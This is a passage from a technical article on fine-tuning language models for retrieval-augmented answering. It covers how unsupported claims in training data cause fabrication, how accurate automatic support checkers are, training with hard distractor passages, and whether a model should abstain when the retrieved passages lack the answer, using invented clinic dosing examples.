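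Hegselmann and colleagues then removed or replaced the marked statements by hand. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, separately on the 100 original summaries and the 100 cleaned ones. On the records of 20 other patients, the model trained on the originals made 52 unsupported or contradicted statements, and the model trained on the cleaned summaries made 31. The cleaned data did not make the model leave out more key facts (3.73 per summary against 3.77). In one example with a made-up record, the model trained on the originals wrote that the patient should increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose with no basis in the record. Twenty patients is a small sample, but the two training sets differed only in the cleaning, so this is fairly direct evidence that unsupported claims in training examples cause fabrication.

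The problem also affects newer models. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to summarize notes from the same hospital database. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in its summaries before fine-tuning and 57 after SFT on summaries written by clinicians. Statements without support in the notes rose from 21 to 50, with unsupported procedures rising from 2 to 11, while contradictions of the notes went from 8 to 7. By these counts, SFT made the model add more to its source but not misread it more often. The summaries also scored higher for fluency, which would make the additions harder to notice.

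Language models that write training responses add unsupported facts too. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara that tests models on summarising a supplied document. In its October 2026 results, the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. *It's All Training* (2026), a recipe for training models entirely on synthetic text, ties each fact the model should memorise to a Wikipedia passage, on the grounds that a teacher model's errors otherwise pass to the student.

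### Answers written from other passages

A response written strictly from the passages can also end up unsupported if the training prompt contains different passages or none. The extreme case is the *FLAME* experiment, in which Lin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the training prompts. With passages in its prompt, the pretrained model averaged 18.6 correct facts and 15.9 wrong ones per biography. The model trained on those biographies, but tested without passages, averaged 13.5 correct and 23.7 wrong. A model trained on less accurate biographies, written without retrieval, averaged nearly as many correct facts (13.4) and fewer wrong ones (21.8).

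Lin and colleagues responded by changing the training answers. For questions that call for facts, they trained Llama-2 70B on answers the pretrained model had written from its own knowledge, and they kept the human answers for everything else. The share of correct facts in the model's biographies rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. Their comparison doesn't include the grounded alternative of leaving the retrieved passages in the training prompts.

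In the reactor exam study, Hwang and colleagues put passages in the RAFT prompts, but not the ones Gemini had used to write the explanations. They chose the prompt's passages with BM25, a formula that scores a chunk by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. They also used BM25 at test time, so the training passages matched deployment. Gemini's passages came from an index that compares texts by numerical representations of their meaning.

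The test was 14 past exam papers, and a human candidate needs 80% to pass a paper. The table gives the percentage of all 697 questions that each version got right, with the number of papers it passed in brackets.

| Fine-tuning | No passages at test time | Fixed-size chunks | Chunks that follow headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.94 (0) | 62.27 (0) | 64.56 (0) |
| Closed-book | 75.61 (4) | 79.77 (8) | 77.62 (5) |
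| RAFT | Not tested | 77.47 (5) | 75.47 (4) |

Hwang and colleagues think the mismatch is the most likely of three reasons for RAFT's deficit of about two points. But the closed-book version learned the same explanations from prompts with no passages, so its prompts supported none of the handbook facts in them, and it still did better. Missing support alone therefore can't explain the gap. For the mismatch to explain it, training on explanations that don't depend on the supplied passages would have to teach the model to give passages less weight. If so, RAFT should gain less from retrieval than the closed-book version, which gained 4.2 points with fixed chunks and 2.0 with the others. This remains a guess without a test of RAFT with no passages.

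Their other two explanations are that the handbook search already returned mostly relevant passages, which left RAFT little to improve, and that the set of weights they trained was too small to learn both skills. Chance is also a serious possibility, because they trained each version only once and acknowledge that variation between training runs could well account for differences of two to three points. They propose measuring how far the two sets of passages overlap. A more direct test would be to have Gemini rewrite the explanations from the BM25 passages and then train again. Even that would reveal little about fabrication if the exam still scored only the chosen option and not the explanation.

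A filter in *S³-R1* (2026), a method for training models to search in several steps, could catch many such mismatches before training. A model answers each synthetic question twice, once from the source passages and once from passages that BM25 retrieves. The question stays in the dataset only if the two answers share enough words. To use this filter on grounded demonstrations, the second answer would have to come from exactly the passages in the training prompt. Word overlap is a poor test for full sentences. "The maximum is 20 mg a day" and "The maximum is 40 mg a day" share six of their seven words, so a lenient threshold would treat them as agreeing. Comparing only the doses would catch the difference.

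### Quoted evidence in WebGPT and GopherCite

Two systems that predate ChatGPT were trained on examples that kept the evidence and the answer together. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a project Schulman helped lead, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser. The demonstrators quoted useful extracts as they browsed. For the last step, the prompt contained the question and those extracts, and the response was the demonstrator's answer. The model thus learned to write from evidence the demonstrator had selected, although demonstrators could still use things they had read but not quoted.

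Raters at OpenAI who compared two model answers could mark how well the references supported each claim. They did no research of their own, and they counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues made this marking optional for most comparisons and trained only on the final verdict about which answer was better. Marking claims may have made raters more careful, but the researchers did not use the labels to filter the data.

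In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) did use support as a filter. Their system, GopherCite, writes an answer followed by a word-for-word quote from a web page. A pretrained model wrote tens of thousands of candidates, and human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it. The quote had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", and raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any further information. Only candidates that passed both tests, about 5,000 in the first round, were used for supervised fine-tuning.

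Menick and colleagues also included the source document for the quote in each training prompt. If the document was too long, they shortened it but kept the quote. This rules out the worst form of the mismatch in the reactor study, because the quoted evidence is always in the prompt.

### Checking one claim at a time

A judgement on the whole answer can miss one bad detail in a long response, so it is safer to check claims separately:

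1. Split the response, including any written reasoning, into claims that could each be true or false on their own. Replace words like "it" so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. Test whether the passages entail each claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must accept the claim too.
3. If a claim fails, delete it, add a passage that supports it, or reject the whole example.
4. Check the edited response again, using the passages that will appear in the training prompt.

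Suppose the clinic's protocol page has two lines: "In renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg a day" and "Give with food if nausea occurs." The pharmacist's answer to the question about kidney disease contains five claims.

| Claim in the invented response | Support on the protocol page | Action |
|---|---|---|
| In kidney disease, the maximum is 20 mg a day. | The first line, since renal impairment means that the kidneys work poorly | Keep |
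| This is half the usual maximum for adults. | Only the 20 mg figure | Add the page that gives 40 mg as the usual maximum |
| The limit is lower because the kidneys clear the drug. | None | Delete |
| Give the drug with food. | Only for patients with nausea | Delete, or restore the condition |
| The patient needs a blood test after two weeks. | None | Delete |

The edited response reads: "In kidney disease, the maximum is 20 mg a day, half the usual maximum for adults. Give the drug with food if nausea occurs." The comparison with the usual dose needs both pages, so a checker that reads one page at a time would wrongly reject it. The claim about food is unsupported even though nearly all its words appear in the protocol, so word matching cannot replace a test of entailment. If the prompt contained only the page on vaccine storage, the first claim would be unsupported too. Deleting it would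 leave no answer, so the pharmacist would have to add the protocol page or reject the example.

The claim about how the body clears the drug may well be true, and the model may even have learned it in training. Teams therefore need a rule for how much background knowledge a response may use. Hegselmann and colleagues allowed general advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed" without a source, but no unsupported facts about the patient. A sensible equivalent for the clinic would let a response rely on the meaning of "renal impairment" without a source, but require one for anything specific to the drug.

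*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes an automated version of this process. Software splits each answer into claims, filters them, and uses the remaining claims as the new training text. One filter checks the claims against reference documents using MiniCheck, a small model built for this purpose. The other uses the language model's internal signals of whether a claim is true. The second filter tended to remove more claims, so the researchers equalised the number of claims before comparing the results. Anyone who tests a support filter faces the same problem, because filtered responses are shorter and a model that learns to write less has fewer chances to make a mistake.

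### How accurate automatic checkers are

Checking by hand is slow. The two students in the hospital study each spent about 18 minutes on every doctor-written summary. Developers therefore often give the job to another model. *FineInstructions* (2026) keeps a question and answer if a small judge model gives them at least 4 out of 5. This also removes some answers that the source doesn't support. But the scale mainly rewards answers that address the question without padding, so a confident "40 mg a day" would score well even if the clinic's protocol didn't support it.

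The toolkit in *CuratorKIT* (2026) tests support more directly by checking each generated answer against its source chunk. It rejects answers that don't meet a threshold and can try to repair them. It also lets users choose a different model as the judge, since models tend to be lenient with their own output.

The usual benchmark for such checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human label. The standard score, as *HalluGuard* (2025) defines it, is

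balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, reported that it averaged 79.51%, about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard, at 79.45%. Progress has been slow, since *HalluGuard* already listed 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open-weight model, in October 2025.

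The average hides large differences between datasets. The table gives GauntletScore's results as percentages.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (outputs of models given source text) | 84.9 | 90.8 |
| AggreFact-CNN (summaries of full news articles) | 95.0 | 57.9 |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Mean of all 11 datasets | 81.9 | 77.2 |

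RAGTruth is probably the closest to grounded demonstrations written by a model. Responses by experts may be more like the news summaries, which are mostly right but can contain one wrong detail. On ExpertQA the checker does little better than guessing, which may be partly due to the data. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists 78.8 for GPT-4o on a dataset of the same name, while the best score among the leading systems on the 2026 leaderboard is 60.6. A gap that large suggests different labels or scoring, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

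The news summaries also give some evidence that checking in small pieces helps. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of the models inside it, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Of the 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly, 8 depended on reading one sentence at a time. However, a stronger model that read whole summaries did almost as well in a smaller sample (75.0% balanced accuracy against 77.1% for GauntletScore). Checking in pieces also made GauntletScore stricter. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while the model that read them whole accepted 88%. GauntletScore often rejected supported claims because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

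Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims in the training data lack support and that the checker performs at its benchmark average. It would catch 77 of the 100 but also flag 163 of the 900 supported claims. Deleting every flagged claim would leave 760, of which 23 are unsupported. The unsupported share would fall from 10% to 3%, but the data would lose 18% of its supported claims. Rejecting every example that contains a flagged claim would lose far more of them. If the checker's errors were independent, a fully supported response with five claims would pass with a probability of only 0.819⁵, or about 37%.

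It therefore makes sense for a person to review the 240 flagged claims and restore the good ones, although the 23 missed claims would stay in the data. A second checker can save some of this work. When two of the models inside GauntletScore both confidently classified a claim as supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims. Simple rules can be unreliable, even for doses. A rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in its source caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

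Even a poor checker can improve training. In tests by Hegselmann and colleagues, MedCat, a program that recognises medical terms, found only about a fifth of the marked errors in model-written summaries, and nearly all its alarms were false. Seethakantha and colleagues nevertheless used it to flag doubtful terms, had a model revise the summaries, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the revised versions. Hallucinations fell from 29 before training to 15 after. Unsupported statements dropped from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8, perhaps because a program that looks for terms missing from the source can't detect a false statement whose terms all appear there.

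## Training with irrelevant passages in the prompt

A passage can support one claim and mislead a model about another. In the invented clinic example, one page gives 40 mg a day as the maximum for adults with healthy kidneys, which supports the remark that the limit in kidney disease is half the usual one. But a search for the drug's maximum dose will often return that page even when no one wants the comparison, and a model may then answer "40 mg a day", which is twice what the protocol allows in kidney disease. That answer would look grounded because the figure is in the prompt, and it would agree with what the model learned in pretraining.

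Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, found that Meta's Llama-2-13B could name the actor who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital* when given no passages. It answered wrongly when the prompt included a passage about an actor called Jason who plays someone else. They examined errors of this kind on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When the passage was a low-ranked result for the same question, the model's wrong answer appeared in it 77% of the time, compared with 37% when the passage came from a search for a different question. Related passages seem to cause errors mostly by giving the model a wrong answer to copy, while unrelated ones often cause errors in some other way.

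Distractors can be divided into three kinds. A random passage, like the clinic's page on vaccine storage, has nothing to do with the question. A merely similar passage, like a page on what the drug treats, shares the subject but contains nothing that could pass for an answer. A highly distracting passage, like the page on healthy adults, contains something of the right type, such as a dose, a date or a name, that belongs to a different case.

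Tests with random passages can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) put one supporting passage among growing numbers of distractors. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random distractors but lost accuracy when they came from a search. Wrong results from better search systems reduced accuracy more. To avoid overstating robustness, *MUDDLE* (2026) tests random and on-topic distractors separately, using whole documents.

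### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and a single irrelevant passage, and tell it to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage does not contain the answer. The passage's score is

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

Amiraz and colleagues read this probability off the first token of NO-RESPONSE, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. In an invented example, if a model declines with probability 0.97 when given only the vaccine page, that page scores 0.03. If it declines with probability 0.1 when given the page on healthy adults, that page scores 0.9. They call a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2.

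The distractor passages must be irrelevant, so a first step removes any passage that contains the correct answer or that an entailment model classifies as supporting it. Without this step, the distractors for a question about dosing patients with kidney disease could include a page on healthy adults with a footnote about halving the dose for these patients.

One weakness of the score is that it also rises when a model ignores the instruction and answers from memory, as the clinic's model might do by writing "40 mg" with only the vaccine page in its prompt. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this affects all passages for a question about equally, so the scores still rank them correctly. That seems right, but the fixed cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 become unreliable when all the scores rise. Falcon-3-3B, a small model that often failed to decline when told to, gave nearly every passage a high score.

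Still, the score does predict harm when the prompt also contains the supporting passage. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.6% of Natural Questions correctly with the supporting passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 73.9% with a hard one. Across seven models, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, with the smallest drop in the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. Scores from different models also correlated strongly, so a small model could probably choose the distractors for training a larger one.

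### Finding hard distractors

An ordinary search is the obvious source of irrelevant passages for training. Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher a search ranks an irrelevant passage, the more distracting it tends to be. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the top results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Apparently, a passage that a good search system mistakes for relevant is likely to mislead the language model too.

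They also altered the search itself. Many search systems turn the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and return the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. Amiraz and colleagues subtracted the vector of the correct answer from that of the question:

search vector = question vector − λ × answer vector

The search favours passages on the question's subject that have little to do with its answer. With λ at 0.5 it returned almost the same passages as before, and with λ at 2 the results drifted off the subject, so λ was set to 1.

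Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of four kinds. The clinic examples below are invented.

| Kind | Invented clinic example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | In liver disease, do not exceed 10 mg a day. |
| Hypothetical or past situation | Under the old protocol, patients with renal impairment could take 30 mg a day. |
| Negation | It is a mistake to think that patients with renal impairment can take 40 mg a day. |
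| Uncertain statement | A visiting doctor thought the limit in renal impairment might be 30 mg. |

On average, uncertain statements were the most distracting of the four, and related topics were the least distracting. In one test, Falcon-3-3B was given a passage linking the song "On the Road Again" to the film *Honeysuckle Rose*, but it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, which a generated passage had mentioned only as a common misconception.

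Search with reranking produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other single method. But for about 48% of the questions, another method produced a more distracting passage, so combining the methods gives a harder set of passages.

### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues built three training sets from the same 800 Natural Questions queries, with five shuffled passages in each prompt:

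- Retrieve uses the top five search results.
- Rerank uses the top five after reranking.
- Hard uses the most distracting passages that any of the methods found. Half of its prompts contain one supporting passage and four of these distractors, and the other half contain five distractors and no supporting passage.

The response was always the correct answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on each set, then tested them on the remaining Natural Questions and on three datasets not used in training. The test prompts mixed all three ways of choosing passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

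| Model | Training set | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 37.9 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 41.9 |
| | Retrieve | 40.7 | 40.1 | 67.6 | 42.1 |
| | Rerank | 39.7 | 39.1 | 64.7 | 41.3 |
| | Hard | 42.8 | 43.2 | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40.3 | 39.3 | 73.5 | 40.6 |
| | Retrieve | 46.9 | 49.5 | 78.7 | 48.0 |
| | Rerank | 47.0 | 51.2 | 79.4 | 48.6 |
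| | Hard | 49.4 | 50.4 | 82.0 | 51.0 |

Hard training did best in seven of the eight comparisons, by up to 7.6 points. These totals depend on the mix of test prompts, and the published figures add up only if roughly half of those prompts are Hard. The results for each condition are more useful to someone whose system shows the model ordinary search results. The results below are for Natural Questions, with and without a supporting passage in the prompt.

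| Model | Training set | Retrieve prompts, with / without | Rerank prompts, with / without | Hard prompts, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 54.9 / 4.2 | 56.3 / 5.7 | 44.3 / 19.4 |
| | Retrieve | 62.8 / 4.2 | 62.1 / 4.1 | 47.8 / 17.0 |
| | Rerank | 61.4 / 4.2 | 63.0 / 5.3 | 46.6 / 14.3 |
| | Hard | 56.8 / 8.8 | 56.2 / 8.9 | 54.0 / 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.1 / 3.3 | 63.6 / 4.1 | 47.9 / 16.4 |
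| | Retrieve | 66.9 / 10.0 | 66.8 / 9.3 | 54.7 / 25.6 |
| | Rerank | 66.0 / 7.1 | 68.9 / 8.5 | 55.7 / 24.8 |
| | Hard | 61.1 / 16.7 | 61.2 / 13.0 | 57.6 / 39.0 |

When the prompt mixed the supporting passage with hard distractors, Hard training beat Retrieve training by 6.2 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger. This is the best evidence in the experiment that training on hard distractors can teach a model to pick the right passage. But when the supporting passage came with ordinary search results, Hard training did about six points worse than Retrieve training and barely better than no fine-tuning. This disadvantage may be specific to Natural Questions. On the other three datasets, Hard training's overall accuracy with ordinary search results ranged from 1.7 points below Retrieve training's to 3.9 points above it.

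The largest gains came when the prompt had no supporting passage, so better reading can't explain them. The models had evidently learned to disregard the passages and answer from memory. That works for trivia, but it would give the clinic's nurses the wrong dose, 40 mg.

The three training sets differ in more than difficulty. Half of the Hard prompts lack a supporting passage, while the test results suggest that only about a fifth of the Retrieve prompts do. Some of the benefits and harms of Hard training may therefore come from the missing passages rather than the harder distractors. Including the supporting passage in every Hard prompt would separate the two effects, and a grounded demonstration requires that passage anyway.

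### The right answer beside the wrong passage

Training a model to give the correct answer whatever the passage says is an older idea. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, fetched several passages for each training question and turned each passage into a separate example with the same response. The loss for one question is

−Σ ln P(answer | passageⱼ, question)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. If the clinic's search returned the protocol page, the page on healthy adults and the vaccine page, this would produce three examples, all with the response "20 mg a day". Only the first would be a grounded demonstration. The other two would train the model to produce a figure that isn't in its prompt.

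Lin, Chen and colleagues did this on purpose, so that the model would ignore misleading passages and "lean into its parametric knowledge" when the search failed. That is reasonable if the model can answer correctly without the passages, as a model with 65 billion parameters often can for questions about Wikipedia topics. If it can't, these examples carry the same risk of fabrication as RAFT's examples without a supporting passage.

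The comparison model was a Llama 65B model fine-tuned on the same tasks without retrieved passages, although its reading-comprehension examples still included the texts the questions were about. The scores are averages over six tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Passages at test time | Fine-tuned without retrieved passages | Fine-tuned with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
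| 3 | 48.1 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 47.8 | 51.0 |

Training with retrieved passages helped throughout, but it helped most when the model had no passages at test time, so these scores are weak evidence that the model got better at reading passages. When the prompt contained five solved examples and ten passages, the two fine-tuned versions scored nearly the same (55.6 and 55.8), and the model without fine-tuning scored slightly higher (56.6).

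Both fine-tuned versions were also trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the correct response is "I don't know" when the passage doesn't answer the question. The paper's appendix includes a case where this conflicts with the training on retrieved passages. The question is about the population of the coastal town where Australia's Oxley Highway ends, but the top search result is about a different road, the Ipswich Motorway. Given that passage, the version trained without retrieved passages answered "I don't know", while the version trained with them answered "10,000", which doesn't appear in the passage.

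The second version still answered the question correctly. RA-DIT runs the model separately on each passage and then combines the answers, giving more weight to passages that the search ranked higher and to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability. The model had given "10,000" a very low probability, and another passage contained the correct figure, 45,698. The first version also produced 45,698 from that passage, but its combined answer was "I don't know". RAFT puts all the passages in one prompt, so there are no separate answers to combine, and a system of that kind would have to avoid the "10,000" in some other way.

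In their RetRobust method, Yoran and colleagues put one passage in each prompt. They chose the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage with equal probability. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 1,000 examples from Natural Questions. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Training passages | Tested with top result | Tested with low-ranked result | Tested with random passage |
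|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Top result only | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| Equal mix | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |

Averaged over this and two other datasets, training on the mix beat training on the top result alone by 3.2 points when the test prompts contained random passages, but by only 0.2 when they contained top results and 0.4 when they contained low-ranked ones. So including irrelevant passages in training helped mainly against random passages, which a decent search rarely returns.

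To avoid training the model to hallucinate, Yoran and colleagues removed questions that a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model could not answer. This is sensible, but GPT-3 may be able to answer questions that Llama-2-13B, the model being trained, can't. They acknowledge that the answer to a remaining question may be in neither the passage nor the trained model's weights. At the clinic, the filter would probably remove most questions about the protocol, since it wasn't in GPT-3's training data.

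*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) criticizes this kind of training more broadly for treating wholly irrelevant passages and partly relevant ones as a single problem, although the model should sometimes pick out the useful part and sometimes decline to answer. The paper proposes updating only the neurons that matter most for handling noisy passages, but this still requires choosing the right response for each prompt.

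### Ordering by difficulty and rewriting passages

Later work changes the order of the examples or makes the distractors by hand. *CL-RAG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also known as DACL-RAG, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B in three stages with five passages per prompt. The easy stage includes at least two passages with the answer, one of them a rewrite of the other. The next stage uses ordinary search results. The hard stage replaces one of those results with a passage from another question or a version with altered facts.

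On four question sets, the staged model gave exactly the right answer 58.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.9% for the RetRobust recipe and 55.7% for plain training on search results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy fell considerably when they dropped the ordering, which suggests that the gain did not come only from the supporting passages that the easy stage adds and the other recipes lack.

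The staged ordering raised accuracy overall, but it doesn't seem to make the model any better at resisting distractors. Replacing one search result in each test prompt with an irrelevant passage lowered the staged model's score by 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 for RetRobust and 1.8 for the untuned model.

In *PrismRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) made distractors by having a language model change the names, places or dates that matter in the supporting passage while keeping its style. A second prompt is used to rate how confusing the result is from 1 to 5, and the process repeats, up to five times, until the rating reaches 4. Each training prompt contains both the original passage and the altered version.

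The recipe also rewrites the question to be more open-ended, so that both passages offer a plausible answer. This could remove the detail that determines which answer is correct. If "What is the maximum dose in kidney disease?" became "What is the maximum dose?", both 20 mg and 40 mg would be defensible, and the training response would be arbitrary. A checker should confirm that the final question still has only one correct answer.

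Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on about 2,600 of these examples and about 7,800 others that teach it to plan its reasoning. Across 12 benchmarks, the average score (correct answers minus hallucinated ones) rose from 78.4% to 83.8%, while their version of RAFT reached 80.9%. To measure the distractors' effect, they left them out of training and tested the model on 643 questions from CRAG, a benchmark of web search questions. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 59.3%, but hallucinations rose only from 22.9% to 23.2%, a difference of about two questions. The distractor examples seem to have helped the model correctly answer questions it would otherwise have left unanswered. Kachuee and colleagues say these examples reduced hallucination, but the figures barely support that claim.

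### Choosing the distractors

Training prompts should probably contain about as many passages as the model will get in use. In RAFT's ablation, training with one to three distractors worked best, but the test prompts contained only three passages. Jin and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with 10, 20 or 40 passages per prompt, or with a varying number. The version trained with 40, the most that fit, did best on Natural Questions however many passages the test prompts contained. This is a reason to err on the high side if the budget covers training on longer prompts.

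The results from Amiraz and colleagues are evidence against using only the most distracting passages. A safer starting point is to keep the supporting passage in every prompt, fill most of the remaining places from ordinary search results, and add hard distractors to a minority of the examples. Nobody in these studies tested that exact mixture, so it needs to be compared with alternatives on prompts like those the model will see. Generated distractors are most useful when the document collection is small. For example, if only one page in a clinic's collection mentions a drug, a search won't find a confusingly similar passage to pair with it.

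Passage order matters less with real search results than in controlled tests. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that Qwen 2.5 7B was influenced more by both supporting passages and hard distractors when they stood at the start or end of a list of five. With real search results, however, no planned order did significantly better than random shuffling, because supporting passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so putting the top results in the best positions increases the influence of both. Jin and colleagues got consistent gains from putting the top results at the two ends, but only with large numbers of passages. For a handful of passages, random shuffling should be enough in training too.

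Most of the distractors should come from the search system that will be used in deployment. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on passages from BM25, from e5 (a system that compares meanings) and from both, then tested each version with those two systems and two that weren't used in training. The version trained on both did best with all four. A model trained on one system's results also coped better with a similar system than with a different one, presumably because similar systems make similar mistakes. A clinic that expects to change its search system could mix in results from a second one. It should also collect new distractors after an upgrade, because a better search system tends to return more confusing wrong pages. In tests by Cuconasu and colleagues, systems that compare meanings put at least one hard distractor in the top ten for over 60% of questions.

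## Choosing the response when the passages lack the answer

Even a good search system sometimes returns no passage that answers the question, and sometimes the document collection doesn't contain the answer. A model needs training examples of this situation, and whoever writes them has to decide how the model should respond.

Suppose someone deletes the sentence "In renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg a day" from the invented clinic's protocol page. A nurse then asks for the maximum dose in kidney disease. The search returns the shortened protocol page, the page that gives 40 mg a day as the limit for adults with healthy kidneys, and the page on vaccine storage. A training example could pair this prompt with any of three responses.

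| Training target | Invented response |
|---|---|
| Abstain | These pages do not give a maximum dose in kidney disease. The 40 mg limit is for adults with healthy kidneys. |
| Answer from memory with a notice | These pages do not give a maximum dose in kidney disease. From general knowledge it may be 40 mg a day, but check this. |
| Give the expert answer anyway | 20 mg a day. |

Training the model to abstain teaches it to check whether the passages contain the answer. An abstention is still grounded, because anyone can read the three pages and confirm that the answer is missing. Abstaining makes sense when the documents are the authority or when a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, and both are true of the clinic. However, the model will withhold some answers it could have given correctly from memory.

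If the model answers from memory and adds a notice that the answer isn't from the passages, readers still get answers they would lose if it declined. This is defensible for general knowledge if the model is usually right and readers take the notice seriously. At the clinic, it would give a nurse a dangerous figure with a warning attached.

The expert answer is correct, but neither the prompt nor the model's weights contain it, so the example trains the model to make up doses. RAFT uses this target in its examples without a supporting passage. Using it makes sense only if tests show that the model can already give the answer without the passage, or if the aim is for the model to memorise a fixed collection of documents.

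### What counts as sufficient context

A passage's relevance to a question is a poor guide to whether a model should answer, because a relevant passage may not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is closely related to the question, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

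Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a rater can apply it to a question that nobody has answered yet, and a context can be sufficient even if it is wrong. Contradictory or inconclusive passages count as insufficient. If the clinic's search returned two undated versions of the protocol, one with a limit of 20 mg and one with 30 mg, the response should report the conflict instead of picking a number.

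In their tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the text matched those labels on 81%. That check would wrongly pass a clinic page that gives "20 mg" as the dose of a different drug.

The passages may cover only part of a question. If the nurse also asks how often to repeat the kidney tests, the response should give the dose and say that the page doesn't cover the tests.

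A model may answer wrongly more often with insufficient passages than with none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The second figure probably covers only the questions whose search results were insufficient. If those questions are harder, as is likely, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the passages.

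Joren and colleagues also report that models decline less often once they have passages. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of that drop is expected, because retrieval is meant to supply missing answers. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, and the passages there were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A model that declined only when the passages were insufficient would have declined about 22.6%, so Gemini's overall rate looks close to right. But it often failed to decline the right questions. On the questions that people had labelled as having insufficient context, Gemini gave a wrong answer to 40.4%, Claude to 36.5% and GPT-4o to 15.4%.

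### Training on the expert answer anyway

Joren and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and, separately, on 2,000 from MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining two to four facts. The prompts included passages. They compared three training mixes. The first always used the correct answer as the response. The second replaced a random fifth of the responses with "I don't know", and the third replaced a fifth only where the context was insufficient. The table gives percentages of correct, declined and wrong responses.

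| Training | MuSiQue: correct / declined / wrong | HotpotQA: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| Correct answer every time | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| "I don't know" in a random fifth | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
| "I don't know" in a fifth, all with insufficient context | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Always training on the correct answer removed every refusal and raised the share of wrong answers by 9 points on MuSiQue and 12 on HotpotQA. This SFT result is direct evidence against the expert-answer target.

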